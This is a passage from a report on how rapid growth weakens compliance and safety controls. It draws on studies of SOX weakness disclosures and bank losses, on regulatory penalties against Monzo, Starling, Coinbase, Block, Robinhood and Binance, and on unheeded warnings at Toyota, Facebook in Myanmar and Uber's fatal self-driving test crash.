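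Disclosing weaknesses in controls can also hurt a company and its managers. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* describes a later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu of 659 companies that corrected their accounts between 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had warned of weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not, although 314 of the 525 admitted to weaknesses afterwards. The companies that had warned beforehand were 5% to 10% more likely to face a class action lawsuit and 15% to 26% more likely to lose a top manager. Rice, Weber and Wu suggest that an earlier warning makes it hard for executives to claim that they didn't know.

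A company can also know that growth has overloaded its accountants and still not call this a material weakness. Mondaq's *In the Matter of Magnum Hunter Resources Corp* describes an SEC case against officers and advisers of an oil and gas company. The SEC found that the finance chief and the chief accounting officer knew how much rapid growth had strained the accounting department. A consulting firm tested the controls and documented "inadequate and inappropriately aligned staffing", but its partner concluded that the problem was not serious enough to count as a material weakness. A study based on disclosures would have counted the company as having sound controls for as long as that judgement stood.

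Rice and Weber's sample is also limited to companies whose weaknesses led to errors large enough to correct. Companies whose weak controls did no visible damage may be more or less open about them, and the 32.4% figure doesn't show which.

### Loan growth and later losses at banks

Studying banks avoids the disclosure problem, because a bad loan eventually shows up as a loss whether or not anyone admits that the bank's checks were poor. In *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2016) studied 664 listed US banks between 1972 and 2013, each with at least $2 billion in assets at 2013 prices. They ranked the banks each year by loan growth over the previous three years, then followed the fastest-growing quarter of banks and the slowest-growing quarter for the next three years.

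The fast growers looked better at first, with a higher return on assets (profit as a share of everything the bank owns) and less money set aside for loans that might go bad. By the third year both comparisons had reversed. The fast growers' return on assets was lower by about a fifth of the average bank's, and they were setting aside more for bad loans. Over the three years, their shares returned over 12 percentage points less than those of the slow growers, after adjustment for how similar shares performed.

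General economic conditions don't explain this, because Fahlenbrach and colleagues compared banks within the same year and got the same result when they excluded recessions. Mergers don't explain it either. Banks that grew through mergers also had poor share returns, but the riskier lending came mainly from banks that expanded by making new loans themselves.

It is less clear that growth strained the banks' organisations. If it had, one might expect poor returns after growth in any kind of asset, but growth in assets other than loans didn't predict them. This could be because some of those assets need little checking. A bank can buy another billion dollars of government bonds without hiring anyone, whereas a billion dollars of small business loans requires thousands of decisions about borrowers. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that all kinds of growth harm returns, but growth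 in work that needs judgement could still do so.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues offer three explanations that they can't fully separate. Bankers may have been too optimistic about their borrowers. Executives may have rewarded loan officers for volume, and the officers may have taken risks that the executives couldn't see, which would be a failure of monitoring in the terms used earlier. Or executives may have known about the risks and hidden them for the sake of short-term results, which would be deliberate neglect. In the version published in 2018, they concluded that the evidence fits overoptimism by banks, analysts and investors.

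The economists Allen Berger and Gregory Udell argued that banks lower their lending standards as staff forget the last wave of bad loans and lose the skills they used to deal with it. They found that a bank's commercial lending grew faster the longer it had been since its last bad period. Their theory resembles loss of experience, except that the forgetting comes before the growth and can happen at a bank that hires nobody.

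The delay before losses appear is the finding that applies most readily to other companies. A bank that triples its lending may see no sign for two or three years that its checks on borrowers have worsened. Its low losses during that time look like evidence of skill, so growth can create false confidence about slow harms such as bad loans.

However, the growth rates were modest by the standards of technology companies. The average bank's lending grew by about 13% a year. Even in the late 1990s, when mergers inflated the figures, median growth among the fastest-growing quarter of banks only approached 40% a year. Lax checks can also cause fast growth in lending, because a bank that asks few questions attracts many borrowers. A later section covers this possibility.

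### Operational losses at large banks

*Haste Makes Waste*, by Frame, McLemore and Mihov, studies banks' operational losses, which come from failures of people, processes or systems, or from outside events such as fraud. These losses are closer than bad loans to what control functions at a technology company try to prevent. The paper uses confidential records that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, collects from large banks. The data cover 376,443 losses of at least $20,000 at 38 bank groups from 2001 to 2018.

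Frame and colleagues measured growth as the change in a bank's total assets over a year. They compared each bank with itself at different times, so lasting differences in culture or business model wouldn't affect the result. When a bank's asset growth was about 17 percentage points higher, its operational losses in the next quarter were 23.8% above average for its size. For a bank with $145 billion in assets, the median in the sample, that is about $8.3 million a quarter.

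If losses rose in a straight line with growth, a bank that doubled its assets in a year would have losses higher than those of a bank that didn't grow by about 140% of the average. But doubling is about six times the variation in growth that Frame and colleagues used to express their result. At that speed, losses could rise much more steeply, or a company built for rapid expansion might cope better than a large bank would.

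Frame and colleagues' analysis of staff numbers is the most useful evidence on whether a fast-growing company has too few people or too many new ones. They found that the link between asset growth and losses came from periods when banks' staff numbers were also growing fastest. The link held for growth through ordinary hiring as well as through mergers. If too few people were the main problem, losses should have risen most when a bank's assets grew and its staff didn't.

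They interpret this as a sign of inadequate oversight or inexperience among new employees. This fits Penrose's argument that existing managers can absorb only so many newcomers at once, and suggests that hiring alone may not protect a fast-growing company. However, they counted all employees, not just those in control functions. A bank that hires 5,000 salespeople and no compliance officers would show fast staff growth, but its control team would still be understaffed.

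Salespeople may well explain the link between growth and losses, given the kinds of loss involved. Overworked or inexperienced clerks would presumably make more processing errors, such as paying the wrong account, but Frame and colleagues found no significant link between growth and losses from processing errors, fraud or system failures. Almost all of the effect came from failures in a bank's duties to its clients, unsuitable products and improper business practices, which together accounted for about three-quarters of all losses. Losses from breaches of employment and workplace safety rules, including injury claims, also rose with growth but were tiny by comparison.

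Pressure to sell could explain that pattern at least as well as inexperience. At Wells Fargo, for example, employees under aggressive sales targets opened as many as 2.1 million accounts without customers' knowledge. Frame and colleagues found that growth was associated with larger losses where executives had stronger financial incentives to take risks. The link was weaker where a larger share of the board was independent of management. Both results were only marginally significant, but they suggest that the harm from growth depends partly on managers' incentives and on who can restrain them.

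Regulators may inspect growing banks more closely and find more to punish, which could also create a misleading link between growth and losses. Frame and colleagues checked this by counting the hours that Federal Reserve staff spent supervising each bank, and the link remained. They also dated each loss to the quarter when the problem began, not when someone discovered it, so a burst of investigations during fast growth wouldn't by itself shift older problems into that period.

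Mergers provided another test of fast growth, since they make a bank larger almost overnight. Frame and colleagues identified 159 mergers and found higher losses per dollar of assets over the following year. This is good evidence that absorbing another company is risky. It is weaker evidence about companies that grow by attracting customers, because a merger also requires combining two computer systems and two sets of rules.

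Growth in the most recent year predicted losses, but growth in earlier years had no detectable additional effect. The extra losses therefore seem to fade, perhaps because controls catch up within a year or so of a burst of growth. In the research on lending, by contrast, three years of growth predicted poor results better than one year did. The timing may differ because a borrower can keep paying for years before defaulting, while a sale is improper as soon as an employee makes it.

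The most important limit is that the link was significant only from 2001 to 2010. From 2011 onwards, Frame and colleagues couldn't distinguish it from zero. They say this is unsurprising because both growth and losses varied much less in the later years. In *Discussion of Haste Makes Waste*, Vickery (2022) asked whether the strict regulation that followed the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 had weakened the link. He also asked whether the real danger is expansion into new products, places and types of customer. A bank that makes more of the same loans may face fewer surprises than one that starts an investment bank.

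Vickery also pointed out that Frame and colleagues' findings on size conflict with earlier research on similar data. Frame and colleagues followed each bank over time and often found lower losses per dollar of assets when the bank was larger, while the earlier research compared different banks and found higher losses at large ones. Vickery suggested that a burst of growth might raise losses at first and lower them later, once the bank is larger. That would fit the earlier distinction between a company's size and its speed of growth.

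### What the research covers at technology companies

Ge and McVay's figures by industry allow a rough comparison between technology companies and others, because their computer category consists largely of internet, software and other technology companies.

| Industry | Companies that disclosed a weakness | All companies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 51 | 853 | 6.0% |
| Services | 27 | 537 | 5.0% |
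| Drugs and medical equipment | 21 | 559 | 3.8% |
| Retail | 17 | 460 | 3.7% |
| Banks and insurance | 22 | 1,377 | 1.6% |
| All industries | 238 | 6,233 | 3.8% |

Technology companies disclosed weaknesses almost four times as often as banks and insurers. Ge and McVay attribute the low figure for banks to a 1991 law that had already required them to report on their controls for a decade. The high figure for technology isn't clear evidence about the effect of growth, because the disclosures date from 2002 to 2004, soon after the dot-com crash, when many technology companies were shrinking.

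The type of weakness is more suggestive. Technology companies accounted for 40% of the weaknesses in revenue recognition, the rules on when a company may count a sale. Such weaknesses make it easier to exaggerate sales. Ge and McVay describe how Symbol Technologies, a maker of barcode scanners, arranged surplus shipments at the end of a quarter to meet its sales targets. The SEC called the company "numbers driven". In a case like this, the pressure comes from the need to appear to be growing, and may be strongest when real growth is slowing.

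Shortages of accounting staff remain common. In Ge and McVay's sample, 82 of the 493 deficiencies concerned training or a lack of qualified people. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026) lists a lack of accounting staff or expertise among the five most common themes in the weaknesses that companies reported for 2025. Each theme applied to at least a fifth of the companies. In a separate study of companies that had just gone public, KPMG quotes one that lacked enough full-time staff with the knowledge to monitor its daily records.

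These counts don't show whether growth caused the shortages. A company that has just gone public faces stricter reporting rules, so its finance team can become inadequate without any change in the business. A private company with the same team would not have had to disclose the problem.

None of these studies measures how many compliance, security or safety staff a company had while its revenue, customers or workforce doubled. Accountants are the only control staff they offer much evidence about. Their position is unusual because the law requires listed companies to publish accounts, and an outside auditor checks them every year. A team that screens new customers for criminals or tests a product for dangerous faults may have no comparable deadline or outside check, so managers under pressure could find it easier to leave it understaffed.

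The research on disclosures also misses the period when many technology companies grow fastest. Ge and McVay studied only companies that filed accounts with the SEC, and they measured each company's age from when its shares began trading. If a start-up grew tenfold in three years as a private company and then slowed down before going public, their data would include it only as a newly listed company and would omit any weaknesses it had developed and repaired before then.

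## Compliance teams that fell behind at online banks and crypto exchanges

Financial regulators have published counts of overdue compliance checks at individual technology companies when penalising them, which none of the research above provides. Online banks and crypto exchanges must check who their customers are, watch transactions for signs of crime and report suspicious activity to the authorities. Each step leaves a dated record, so investigators can later work out how far behind the staff fell.

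These records cover only companies that regulators punished, so they show how controls failed but not how often controls fail at fast-growing companies. Most also come from settlements, in which both sides have reasons to compromise on the wording. Growth can't be the only cause, since regulators have fined long-established banks such as Barclays for similar failings.

### What Monzo's checks missed

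Monzo is a British bank without branches, where customers open accounts on a smartphone app. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British banks behave, fined it £21.1 million in July 2025. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), Monzo grew from 590,000 customers in February 2018 to 5.8 million four years later. This averages about 77% a year, a little short of hypergrowth. Revenue rose much faster, from £2.7 million to £154 million, or by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

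Monzo wanted people to join with minimal "friction". Applicants sent a selfie video, which the bank compared with the photograph on an identity document. It didn't ask what they did for a living or how they planned to use the account. In early 2019 it also stopped requiring applicants to pass an address check against credit reference agencies' records.

Some customers then gave their address as Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street or Monzo's own office. Others gave a British address and soon ordered a replacement card to be sent abroad. Monzo's policy was to serve only people living in the UK, but in May 2020 it told the FCA that it doubted whether all its customers lived there.

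Monzo dropped the address check after finding that about 20% of its existing customers had failed it and concluding that failure was not a reliable sign of criminal intent. But among customers it considered higher-risk, 47% had failed. By those figures, someone who failed was more than twice as likely as the average customer to be in the higher-risk group. The check was therefore informative, although it would also have inconvenienced many honest people. The FCA accepts that guidance at the time didn't require the check.

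Monzo was also slow to adopt a check that it knew would help. In August 2018 it compared a random sample of 69,685 customers with the database of CIFAS, a service through which companies share records of suspected fraud. About one in eleven matched, a high rate by CIFAS's standards. Monzo's board approved membership in March 2020, and the bank began screening applicants against the database that July. By January 2021 it had identified about 53,600 customers who failed the screening and planned to close the accounts of more than half of them.

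Monzo relied instead on software that flagged unusual transactions after an account was open. Without knowing a customer's job or plans, its staff had little basis for deciding what was unusual. In the first half of 2019, they closed 45% of alerts as "undecided". Later that year, outside reviewers found that some people doing key monitoring work lacked experience, training and guidance. Another independent reviewer examined 30 alerts that staff had not escalated and disagreed with the outcome in 14. The sample is small, but it suggests a loss of experience as well as a shortage of staff.

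### Whether Monzo could have kept up

Growth explains part of what happened at Monzo. In 2016 a consultant judged the bank's policies adequate for its size and complexity. The FCA concluded that Monzo's reliance on monitoring customers after they joined became inadequate as its customer base and product range grew. Monzo also had backlogs in its reviews of politically exposed persons, whose public positions give them more opportunity for corruption.

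Monzo's managers had plenty of warning. In December 2017 the FCA told the bank that it knew too little about its customers. Monzo's own compliance staff raised the same concern a year later, and two internal reports repeated it in 2019. In one of those reports, staff called the gap a "regulatory breach". Monzo still did not collect the information before August 2020.

Adding a question about occupation to an app takes much less work than training hundreds of analysts, although using the answers well would have taken more. Compliance staff identified the problem but could not get it fixed, so this failure seems to reflect a lack of authority more than a lack of capacity. Monzo also had no permanent money laundering reporting officer, the person in charge of a British bank's anti-money-laundering work, for about 18 months from October 2018, and other senior staff filled the role temporarily.

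The FCA classed the breaches as negligent or inadvertent. In January 2018, Monzo had told the FCA that its board had seen the regulator's criticisms and that the bank was taking appropriate action. Monzo later cooperated with the investigation, and settling early cut its fine by 30%.

### The restriction that Monzo breached

From 5 August 2020, Monzo was not allowed to open accounts for high-risk customers. The terms set out 19 criteria for what counted as high-risk. The restriction was formally voluntary, because Monzo applied for it at the FCA's request. It limited growth only narrowly, since Monzo could keep adding other customers while it repaired its controls.

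By the end of June 2022, Monzo had opened 33,039 accounts in breach of the restriction. Of these, 26,325 belonged to high-risk customers. For the other 6,714, staff had not taken or documented the extra steps that the restriction required. Monzo also failed to apply some of the new checks properly to applications connected with 167,444 accounts. It estimated that this might have let in 34,262 high-risk customers, some of whom may already be counted in the breaches.

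Many of the errors were basic. Monzo didn't apply the new checks to applications already in progress when the restriction began. It also accepted applications from devices that at least two other customers had already used, which the terms prohibited. After reporting its first breach in February 2021, the bank told the FCA that it had found no systemic problem. It then reported more breaches, agreed in June to review everything, and found further problems by September.

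A law firm that Monzo hired traced the breaches to weak governance. It was sometimes unclear who was responsible for which part of the restriction, few specialists were available to work on it, and some key employees didn't know it existed. Some staff, including those responsible for testing the checks, didn't realise that the checks had to satisfy the FCA's terms. The bank needed to tell its existing staff what to build and then test whether it worked, so more analysts would not have solved the problem.

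The FCA's usual formula produced a penalty of roughly £0.8 million for breaching the restriction, because Monzo had earned only about £4.5 million from the accounts involved. The FCA added £10 million, partly because companies might otherwise decide that the financial gains from growth outweighed the risk of a fine. The breach accounted for more than a third of the total fine before the settlement discount.

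Monzo hired many more financial crime staff and reviewed 217,000 customers. It removed 44,163 of them, just under 1% of all its customers. The FCA lifted the last of its restrictions in February 2025, four and a half years after imposing them. Monzo grew a great deal while it was fixing its controls, and had more than 12 million customers by April 2025.

### Four more companies compared

Starling is another British online bank, and Coinbase runs a cryptocurrency exchange. Block owns Cash App, an American app for sending money and buying Bitcoin, and Robinhood runs a share-trading app. The figures for Starling come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). Those for Coinbase and Block come from the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* (2023) and *Consent Order* (2025), respectively. The Robinhood figures come mainly from AML Intelligence, a trade publication, and SteelEye,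 a compliance software company, which both described an SEC order.

| Company | Growth | Backlog or staffing | Delay in reporting suspicious activity | Penalty | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monzo | 590,000 customers in 2018, 5.8 million in 2022 | Inexperienced reviewers; backlogs in some reviews | Not given | £21.1 million | Restriction on new accounts, outside reviewer, more staff |
| Starling | 43,000 customers in 2017, 3.6 million in 2023 | Too few financial crime staff in 2021 and 2022 | Not given | £29.0 million | Restriction on new accounts, daily automated checks, more staff |
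| Coinbase | Monthly transactions up 25-fold from January 2020 to November 2021 | Over 100,000 alerts at the end of 2021 | More than six months in some cases | $50 million, plus $50 million to spend on compliance | Independent monitor |
| Block | About 54 million active Cash App accounts by 2023 | 18,000 alerts in 2018, over 169,000 by 2020 | 129 days on average, from alert to report | $40 million | Independent monitor, more staff, limits on accounts per customer |
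| Robinhood | 5.1 million funded accounts at the end of 2019, 22.7 million at the end of 2021 | Over 10,000 cases past an internal deadline at the end of 2020 | 198 days on average in late 2020, 125 a year later | $45 million, for many kinds of violation | New case-tracking system, more experienced managers |

The backlogs aren't directly comparable, partly because each company chooses its own settings for what its software flags. Robinhood's figure includes only cases that had passed a 45-day deadline, while the figures for Coinbase and Block also include newer alerts.

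The data on reporting delays have a different weakness, because they cover only the reports that companies eventually filed. A company that works through its oldest cases files many late reports, which raises its average delay and would make it appear slower than a company that abandoned those cases.

### Coinbase's thousand contractors

Coinbase's compliance problem comes closest to being purely a lack of capacity. New York regulators said its backlog of alerts built up largely because the company could not predict or manage their number and had too few compliance staff. They called its growth "dramatic and unexpected". New sign-ups in May 2021 were 15 times their level in January 2020, and transactions rose even more.

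If alerts rose in step with transactions, then under the hiring model above, a company with a six-month hiring delay could have covered only about 42% of its alerts. But the regulators may have chosen peak months for their comparison, which would exaggerate the underlying growth. Staff hired for a peak can also have too little to do when trading slows, so companies that hesitated to hire were not necessarily careless.

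But Coinbase's controls were already poor before its unexpected growth in 2020 and 2021. The New York State Department of Financial Services examined the company's work between July 2018 and December 2019 and found serious deficiencies. Customer files often contained little more than a copy of a photo ID. Coinbase had known about some of the problems since at least 2018, so the later growth can't explain why it hadn't fixed them.

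Of these cases, Coinbase's attempt to catch up most clearly shows the limits of fast hiring. In late 2021 it promised to clear the backlog by the end of February 2022, and it brought in more than a thousand outside contractors, at a time when the whole Coinbase group employed just over 4,000 people. In April 2022 Coinbase told the regulator that the backlog was gone.

Three of the contractors had cleared about 73,000 alerts between them. An audit firm sampled their work and found that more than half of it failed a quality check. For one contractor, 96% of a sample of 186 alerts of a particular kind failed. Coinbase could no longer rely on the reviews and decided to review about 52,000 alerts again. A failed check doesn't prove that the transaction was criminal, since a reviewer may reach the right answer without documenting it properly.

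Coinbase's training had not been suitable for so many people, and the company hadn't properly tracked who attended. This fits Penrose's argument about absorbing newcomers. Coinbase had made up its capacity shortfall with less experienced staff, so the size of the backlog alone would have wrongly suggested a complete recovery.

The delays affected customers and law enforcement. Regulators found signs of possible money laundering and drug trafficking among the delayed alerts. Coinbase's weak checks also allowed a fraudster to open an account in a company's name and move more than $150 million through it in a day. Coinbase learned of the fraud six days later from that company's bank. Investigators eventually recovered the money.

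Coinbase acknowledged its failures in checking customers and monitoring transactions. It called the settlement "a critical step", according to Fortune (2023). Judging by the evidence in the order, Coinbase could not have kept up with the alerts in 2021 through ordinary hiring, but it could have started that year with much better controls.

### Growing backlogs at Block and Robinhood

Block's backlog of unreviewed alerts grew more than ninefold between 2018 and 2020. The New York State Department of Financial Services attributed this partly to Block's failure to predict how many alerts Cash App's new customers would generate. It also mentioned new monitoring tools, which produced more alerts. Part of the backlog may therefore have come from better detection.

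Block's procedures gave analysts 60 days to review an alert and recommend whether to report it. Between February 2021 and September 2022, an average of 70 days passed before a case investigation began. Block took an average of 129 days to file a report, and some reports took over a year. The wait for an investigation to begin seems to have accounted for more than half of the average filing time.

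Block's backlog was visible for at least two years, while a sudden surge could excuse only a few months of delay. PYMNTS's *Block Fined $40 Million for Cash App's Anti-Money Laundering Failures* quotes the regulator's finding that Block left it "unaddressed for a significant period of time". Managers may at first have been unable to hire quickly enough, but by 2020 they had either decided that other work mattered more or badly underestimated the problem again.

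Other failures at Block had little to do with staff numbers. When using data from one of its two suppliers, Block's system raised no alert about a Bitcoin transfer until more than 1% of the recipient's wallet was linked to terrorism. It didn't block transfers automatically until that share exceeded 10%. The regulator found no risk analysis that justified thresholds above zero. A company can change such settings without hiring anyone, although lower thresholds would have added to the backlog.

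Cash App also let people open accounts with limited features without fully verifying their identity. Block limited how much each account could transfer but not how many accounts a person could open. In one case, it reported 91 people who held 16,811 accounts, an average of about 185 each. Counting such accounts as separate customers can inflate growth figures.

Block did not admit the findings. It said the matter mainly concerned Cash App's "past compliance program" (Claims Journal, 2025). The fine was one of several. CSBS's *State Regulators Issue $80 Million Penalty to Block, Inc., Cash App* describes an earlier settlement with 48 state regulators that also required Block to hire an independent consultant.

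Robinhood was growing rapidly well before its worst delays. Its customer accounts rose from about one million in 2016 to six million in October 2018, according to the Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order*. SteelEye's *Robinhood Fine* reports that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers, found that in August 2018 Robinhood temporarily stopped producing a report on suspicious trading in low-priced shares because the file was too large to open.

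That failure came from software Robinhood had outgrown. In 2019, the company identified the need for a system to track its investigations as critical, but it didn't install one until late 2021. Until then, staff used spreadsheets and shared folders. New software takes time to choose and test, but a two-year wait for something managers considered critical suggests they gave it too little priority.

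Robinhood's recovery is evidence that a company can shorten its delays in reporting suspicious activity without first slowing its growth. Its funded accounts rose from 12.5 million to 22.7 million during 2021, according to SteelEye. That year its average reporting delay fell from 198 days to 125, and it cleared its backlog by mid-2022. A 125-day delay was still very long, as US rules normally require companies to file within 30 days of detecting suspicious activity.

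Robinhood's general counsel said that most of the SEC's findings were "historical matters" that the company had already addressed. ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported that Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the allegations. But the SEC announced that both Robinhood businesses involved had admitted certain findings, according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood to Settle SEC Charges of 'Broad Array' of Violations*. Both accounts could be partly right if Robinhood admitted some findings and neither admitted nor denied the rest.

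### Starling's faulty sanctions check

Starling's most serious failure began when the bank was small. In July 2017 it set up software to check its customers against the UK's list of people under financial sanctions. Because of a mistake in the settings, the software looked only for people on the list who had British citizenship or residency. When Starling found the fault in January 2023, the software was checking for only 39 of the 3,088 people on the list. At least one person under sanctions had opened an account.

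This control had never worked, so growth didn't erode it. But the fault became more dangerous as the number of customers it checked rose from tens of thousands to millions. The number of payments from abroad also rose, from 385 in 2017 to more than a million in 2023.

Staff could have exposed the mistake by entering the name of a foreign politician under sanctions, which the software would have missed. Starling had no formal method for testing the system, and nobody reacted when it produced no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months. When software replaces clerks, one wrong setting can disable a check for every customer at once.

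Another part of the system did become outdated as the bank grew. Starling still compared its customers with the sanctions list only once every 14 days, as it had when it was smaller. Once it looked for the problem, it corrected the main fault within two weeks and moved to daily checks. The repair was quick because it depended on software, but reviewing the payments made since 2017 took until September 2024.

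Starling also breached a restriction much like Monzo's. It agreed in September 2021 not to open accounts for high-risk customers, then opened 54,359 accounts in breach of the terms. A consultancy found that senior managers lacked the experience to carry out the restriction and that the financial crime team was understaffed. Nobody had told the engineers who had to change the bank's systems about the restriction. Breaches fell sharply after Starling introduced automated daily checks in 2023, but the bank didn't have a month without a breach until April 2024.

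Some evidence suggests that Starling's failures came from choice as well as incompetence. The FCA had warned Starling in March 2021 that it was screening only for people with links to the UK, nearly two years before the bank says it found the fault. Starling had accepted, with little explanation, the risk of missing others. Some of the information managers received about the restriction also focused on how to reduce or remove it rather than on whether the bank was complying.

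Starling had little to gain from deliberately defying the restriction, however. The FCA estimated that the bank gained only £900,000 from the customers it should have refused, a small fraction of the £29 million fine. Starling couldn't have known those exact figures in advance, but they make confusion a more likely explanation than a deliberate choice. The FCA again classed the breaches as negligent or inadvertent. In its public response, Starling Bank (2024) fully accepted the findings and apologised.

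### Binance and the choice to put growth first

Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, is a much clearer case of deliberate neglect. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to US charges that included failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty and resigned as chief executive.

According to the US Department of Justice, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, put growth ahead of compliance with US law and told employees that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". For years, Binance let many customers trade with only an email address. It announced in 2019 that it would block American customers, but executives helped some of the most valuable ones keep trading by concealing where they were.

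Prosecutors had evidence of what Binance executives intended. Regulators documented warnings and slow responses at Monzo and Coinbase, but the slowness could have resulted from overwork, optimism or indifference.

Backlogs can be a misleading measure of controls, because a company that doesn't look for suspicious transactions has no queue of alerts and no late reports. The US Treasury found that Binance had never filed a report of suspicious activity with the American authorities, despite well over 100,000 suspicious transactions. Judged only by its queue and late reports, Binance could have looked better than Coinbase, which at least had a record of the alerts it hadn't reviewed.

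Binance accepted responsibility and agreed to independent monitoring. It said publicly that it had grown extremely fast in a new industry and had made misguided decisions along the way. Fast growth may have made compliance harder, but it doesn't explain why executives helped customers get around the company's own rules.

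## Safety warnings that went unheeded at Toyota, Facebook, Uber and Silicon Valley Bank

A control function can spot a danger and still fail to prevent harm if nobody with power acts on the warning. At Toyota, Facebook, Uber and Silicon Valley Bank, people inside or close to each company had warned of at least part of the danger before the worst damage occurred. Investigators later examined all four cases, though their powers and independence varied widely.

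Managers also receive alarming emails that turn out to be wrong, and these don't lead to inquiries. Investigators who know the outcome may find a warning clearer than it seemed at the time. These cases therefore can't show how often a warning should stop a business. They are better evidence of who could have acted, and of whether a safeguard had weakened or had never existed.

### Toyota's explanation for its recalls

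Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda, apologised to the US Congress in February 2010, after the company recalled 8.5 million cars. Drivers had reported that their cars sped up on their own. He apologised specifically for a crash in California the previous summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota president apologizes at House hearing*.

Akio Toyoda, Toyota's president, said in testimony published by Toyota (2010) that he feared the company's growth "may have been too quick". WBUR's *Toyota CEO Apologizes For Recall, Accidents* (2010) reports his admission that Toyota had expanded faster than it could develop its people and organisation. He said that Toyota had traditionally put safety first, quality second and sales volume third, but that these priorities had become confused.

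Toyota was growing quickly for a large carmaker, but far more slowly than a company in hypergrowth. It sold about 6 million vehicles in the year to March 2003 and about 9 million five years later, growing about 8% a year. At that rate, sales take about nine years to double. If Toyota did grow faster than it could train people, it must have been able to train them only slowly, perhaps because car engineers take so long to become experienced.

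Many critics suspected a fault in the electronic throttle control. Toyota maintained that the system had duplicate safeguards and would limit or stop the engine if anything went wrong, according to the company's *Section 3. Recommitment to Quality*. The US road safety regulator asked NASA engineers to investigate. In February 2011 the regulator reported that the engineers had found no electronic fault capable of causing dangerous high-speed acceleration, though NASA cautioned that this didn't prove such a fault was impossible. The regulator identified two mechanical causes, accelerator pedals that stuck and floor mats that trapped them.

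This finding neither confirms nor refutes Toyoda's explanation, because overstretched engineers could miss a sticking pedal as easily as a software error. But he gave his explanation a year before the regulator established what was wrong with the cars, so he couldn't have based it on a full account of the faults.

The stronger evidence is how Toyota acted once it knew about the defects. Toyota was famous for letting factory workers stop the production line, but only its managers could order a recall. In April 2010 the regulator sought a $16.4 million fine because Toyota had known about the sticking pedals for at least four months without reporting them, and Toyota agreed to pay. In 2014 it paid $1.2 billion to settle a US criminal case and admitted that it had misled American consumers about both defects.

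Growth is a poor explanation for that delay, since Toyota had already found the pedal defect and didn't need more engineers to report it. Blaming growth was also fairly convenient for Toyoda, who had become president in June 2009, after most of the expansion. He may have been right that growth lowered the quality of Toyota's cars, but his testimony is the main evidence for that. The official findings mostly concern specific defects and the company's failure to disclose them.

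### Facebook's reviewers in Myanmar

Few people in Myanmar had a mobile phone until foreign operators began selling cheap connections in 2014. By 2018 about 20 million of the country's 50 million people used Facebook, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018). Military officers and nationalists used the site to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

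Reuters reported in August 2018 that David Madden, a technology entrepreneur working in Myanmar, had warned Facebook in a 2015 talk at its headquarters. He compared the company's possible role in the country to that of the radio stations that incited killings during the Rwandan genocide. Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015, according to Reuters, and about 60 by mid-2018, most of them contractors in Malaysia.

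With 60 reviewers for 20 million users, Facebook had one reviewer for about every 330,000 people. The ratio was almost certainly worse in early 2015, because two reviewers would have matched it only if Facebook had fewer than 670,000 users in the country. Judged by staff numbers alone, content review therefore got stronger between 2015 and 2018. Facebook seems to have entered Myanmar with almost no capacity to review posts there, and then to have spent years adding it.

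Growth in users made Facebook's lack of Burmese-speaking reviewers more harmful, but managers could have closed much of the gap earlier. Facebook made a profit of almost $16 billion in 2017 and could easily have paid for a hundred more reviewers. There was no shortage of Burmese speakers, although training them to apply Facebook's rules would have taken time. In August 2018 Facebook said it would have at least 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers by the end of the year.

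Facebook's executives could also act without reviewing millions of posts. In August 2018, a year after the campaign against the Rohingya began, they removed the accounts of Myanmar's army chief and other military figures. The people who had warned the company could only ask for this kind of action, because they had no power to close an account or delay a new feature.

Between May and September 2018, the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) assessed Facebook's impact on human rights in Myanmar. Facebook commissioned and paid for the work, but BSR kept control of the content, according to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). In *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted on Facebook's behalf the conclusion that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

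Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called BSR's assessment of Facebook "anodyne" and disputed press coverage that had treated it as a confession. BSR was asked to identify harms to human rights and recommend ways to reduce them, not to establish which executives received which warnings and what they decided. A United Nations fact-finding mission, which Facebook did not pay for, more bluntly called the company's response "slow and ineffective".

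The evidence of improvement is also hard to interpret. Facebook (2018) said it took action on about 64,000 pieces of content in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018, or roughly 700 a day. A rising count could reflect better detection or more hate speech, and to distinguish between them we would need to know what share of the hate speech Facebook caught.

### The safeguards Uber removed before the Tempe crash

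Uber set up its Advanced Technologies Group in 2015 to develop self-driving cars. By March 2018 the unit had over 1,000 employees in five locations. On the evening of 18 March, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

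The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber's engineers also hadn't programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its human operators to watch for them.

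The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, because many such alarms were false, and not to brake hard at all if doing so could only soften a crash. The car relied on its human operator to take over. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could have avoided the crash.

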